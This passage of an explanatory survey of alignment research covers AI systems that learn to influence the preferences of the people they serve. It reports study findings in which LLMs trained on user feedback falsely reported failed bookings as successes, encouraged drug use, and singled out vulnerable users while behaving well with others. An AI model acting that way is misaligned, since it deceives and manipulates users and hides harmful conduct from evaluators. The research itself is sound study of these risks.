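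Goldstein suggests two repairs. One lowers the weight on future utilities as they become more generous. With staples at 10, a weight of 8/9 on the present function makes the agent indifferent to the switch, and with staples at 100 the weight has to be 98/99. An indifferent agent has no reason to manipulate anyone or to cooperate. The other repair counts future utilities only for actions that take little effort, measured by computation. This would include accepting an offer but not running a campaign of manipulation. Goldstein acknowledges that an agent could still manipulate people through many small actions that each take little effort. This is a serious weakness for a language model, which needs about as much computation to write a misleading sentence as an honest one.

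### Do trained systems learn to influence people?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on approval and disapproval from simulated users to test whether such training can produce manipulation and deception. A booking assistant learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage violence and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their background and behaved well with everyone else.

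The test closest to a DR-MDP involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who did it enjoyed it and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic. In the other tests, the model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that training can teach a chatbot to act on an incentive to influence users where one exists, but not how often real users create one. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

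Evidence from real conversations is more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. The model sometimes scored answers that could disempower users above the available alternatives, but it showed no strong general preference for them. One possible reason is that the data records satisfaction in the moment instead of later effects. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for datasets that follow users' preferences over longer periods.

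An agent that is supposed to limit its influence also has to predict it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved in 1,035 conversations with language models. The best models' predictions correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5. Models can learn to detect manipulative tactics, but the presence of these tactics didn't correspond to how much people's beliefs changed. Filtering for manipulative wording is therefore a poor substitute for measuring influence, and the function T in a DR-MDP still has to be largely guessed.

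### Changing how people express a preference

Some influence on people's answers is harmless, and even useful. RLHF requires an assumption about how people compare two stretches of behaviour. One common assumption is that people prefer the stretch that collects more reward, and another is that they prefer the one with better decisions. These assumptions can imply different preferences in a driving game with points for coins and for reaching a goal, because a car may collect more points in the first few moves by taking a worse route.

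*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to make people's answers fit whichever of two assumptions the program used. One experiment showed people the relevant totals for each stretch of behaviour, another trained them to compare stretches in the chosen way, and a third changed only the wording of the question. The first two brought answers close to either assumption. Changing the wording helped less, and its effect was significant only for some assumptions and settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, their answers no longer fitted one of the two assumptions, perhaps because they were tired.

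In the notation above, these experiments change P(o | θ), the chance of each answer given what the person wants, but not θ itself. The desk's owner, who carried the coffee cup to a shelf for the robot's benefit, still wanted the same papers kept. The robot's belief becomes more accurate, and the owner gets more of what they already wanted. Talking the owner into a paperless office changes θ, so the robot's belief can be perfectly accurate even though the owner loses papers they originally wanted to keep.

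The researchers could rely on this distinction because the game's points fixed the reward function, but it is harder to draw elsewhere. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a self-driving car, and their choices changed after researchers influenced their beliefs about what the car could do. In a DR-MDP, θ can include beliefs, so this may count as a change in the reward function, even though the people presumably still wanted safe driving. Carroll and colleagues would rather not count belief changes this way, but they think current learning methods can't reliably separate beliefs from preferences.

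### People without a single utility function

All these models assume that θ specifies a reward function at any moment. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) denies that a person has one. The paper relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A utility function puts every outcome on one scale, so if Berlin is right, none can represent a person's values completely. An assistance game can represent uncertainty about which utility function someone has, but not about whether they have one at all.

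Spizzirri objects to the natural reply of keeping several utility functions, as Benavoli and colleagues do for incomplete preferences, because the system must eventually act. When the functions disagree, it has to use a hidden weighting, pick arbitrarily or ask a human, and people can't make every decision. He also rejects higher-order preferences about how to settle conflicts, since these are values too and can conflict in the same way. He thinks regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with a newer one.

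The best answer is to make a weaker claim about what θ represents. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer from them in their current state. They doubt that anyone has one true reward function underlying those inferred in different states, and they need eight objectives because the inferred functions conflict. A person could also have several reward functions in a single state. Like machines, people have to act even when their values have no common measure, as when they choose careers.

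The robot also doesn't have to ask about everything. Suppose the desk's owner cares about both tidiness and records. The robot can discard duplicate flyers without asking, because doing so is consistent with both values, and ask about old contracts, where the two values conflict. The number of questions then depends on how often the owner's values conflict, not on how many decisions the robot makes. This answers much of Spizzirri's point about scale, but it means giving up the idea that the robot is estimating a fact about what is good for its owner. It also relies on the owner's answers about the contracts, which months of living with the robot may have shaped.
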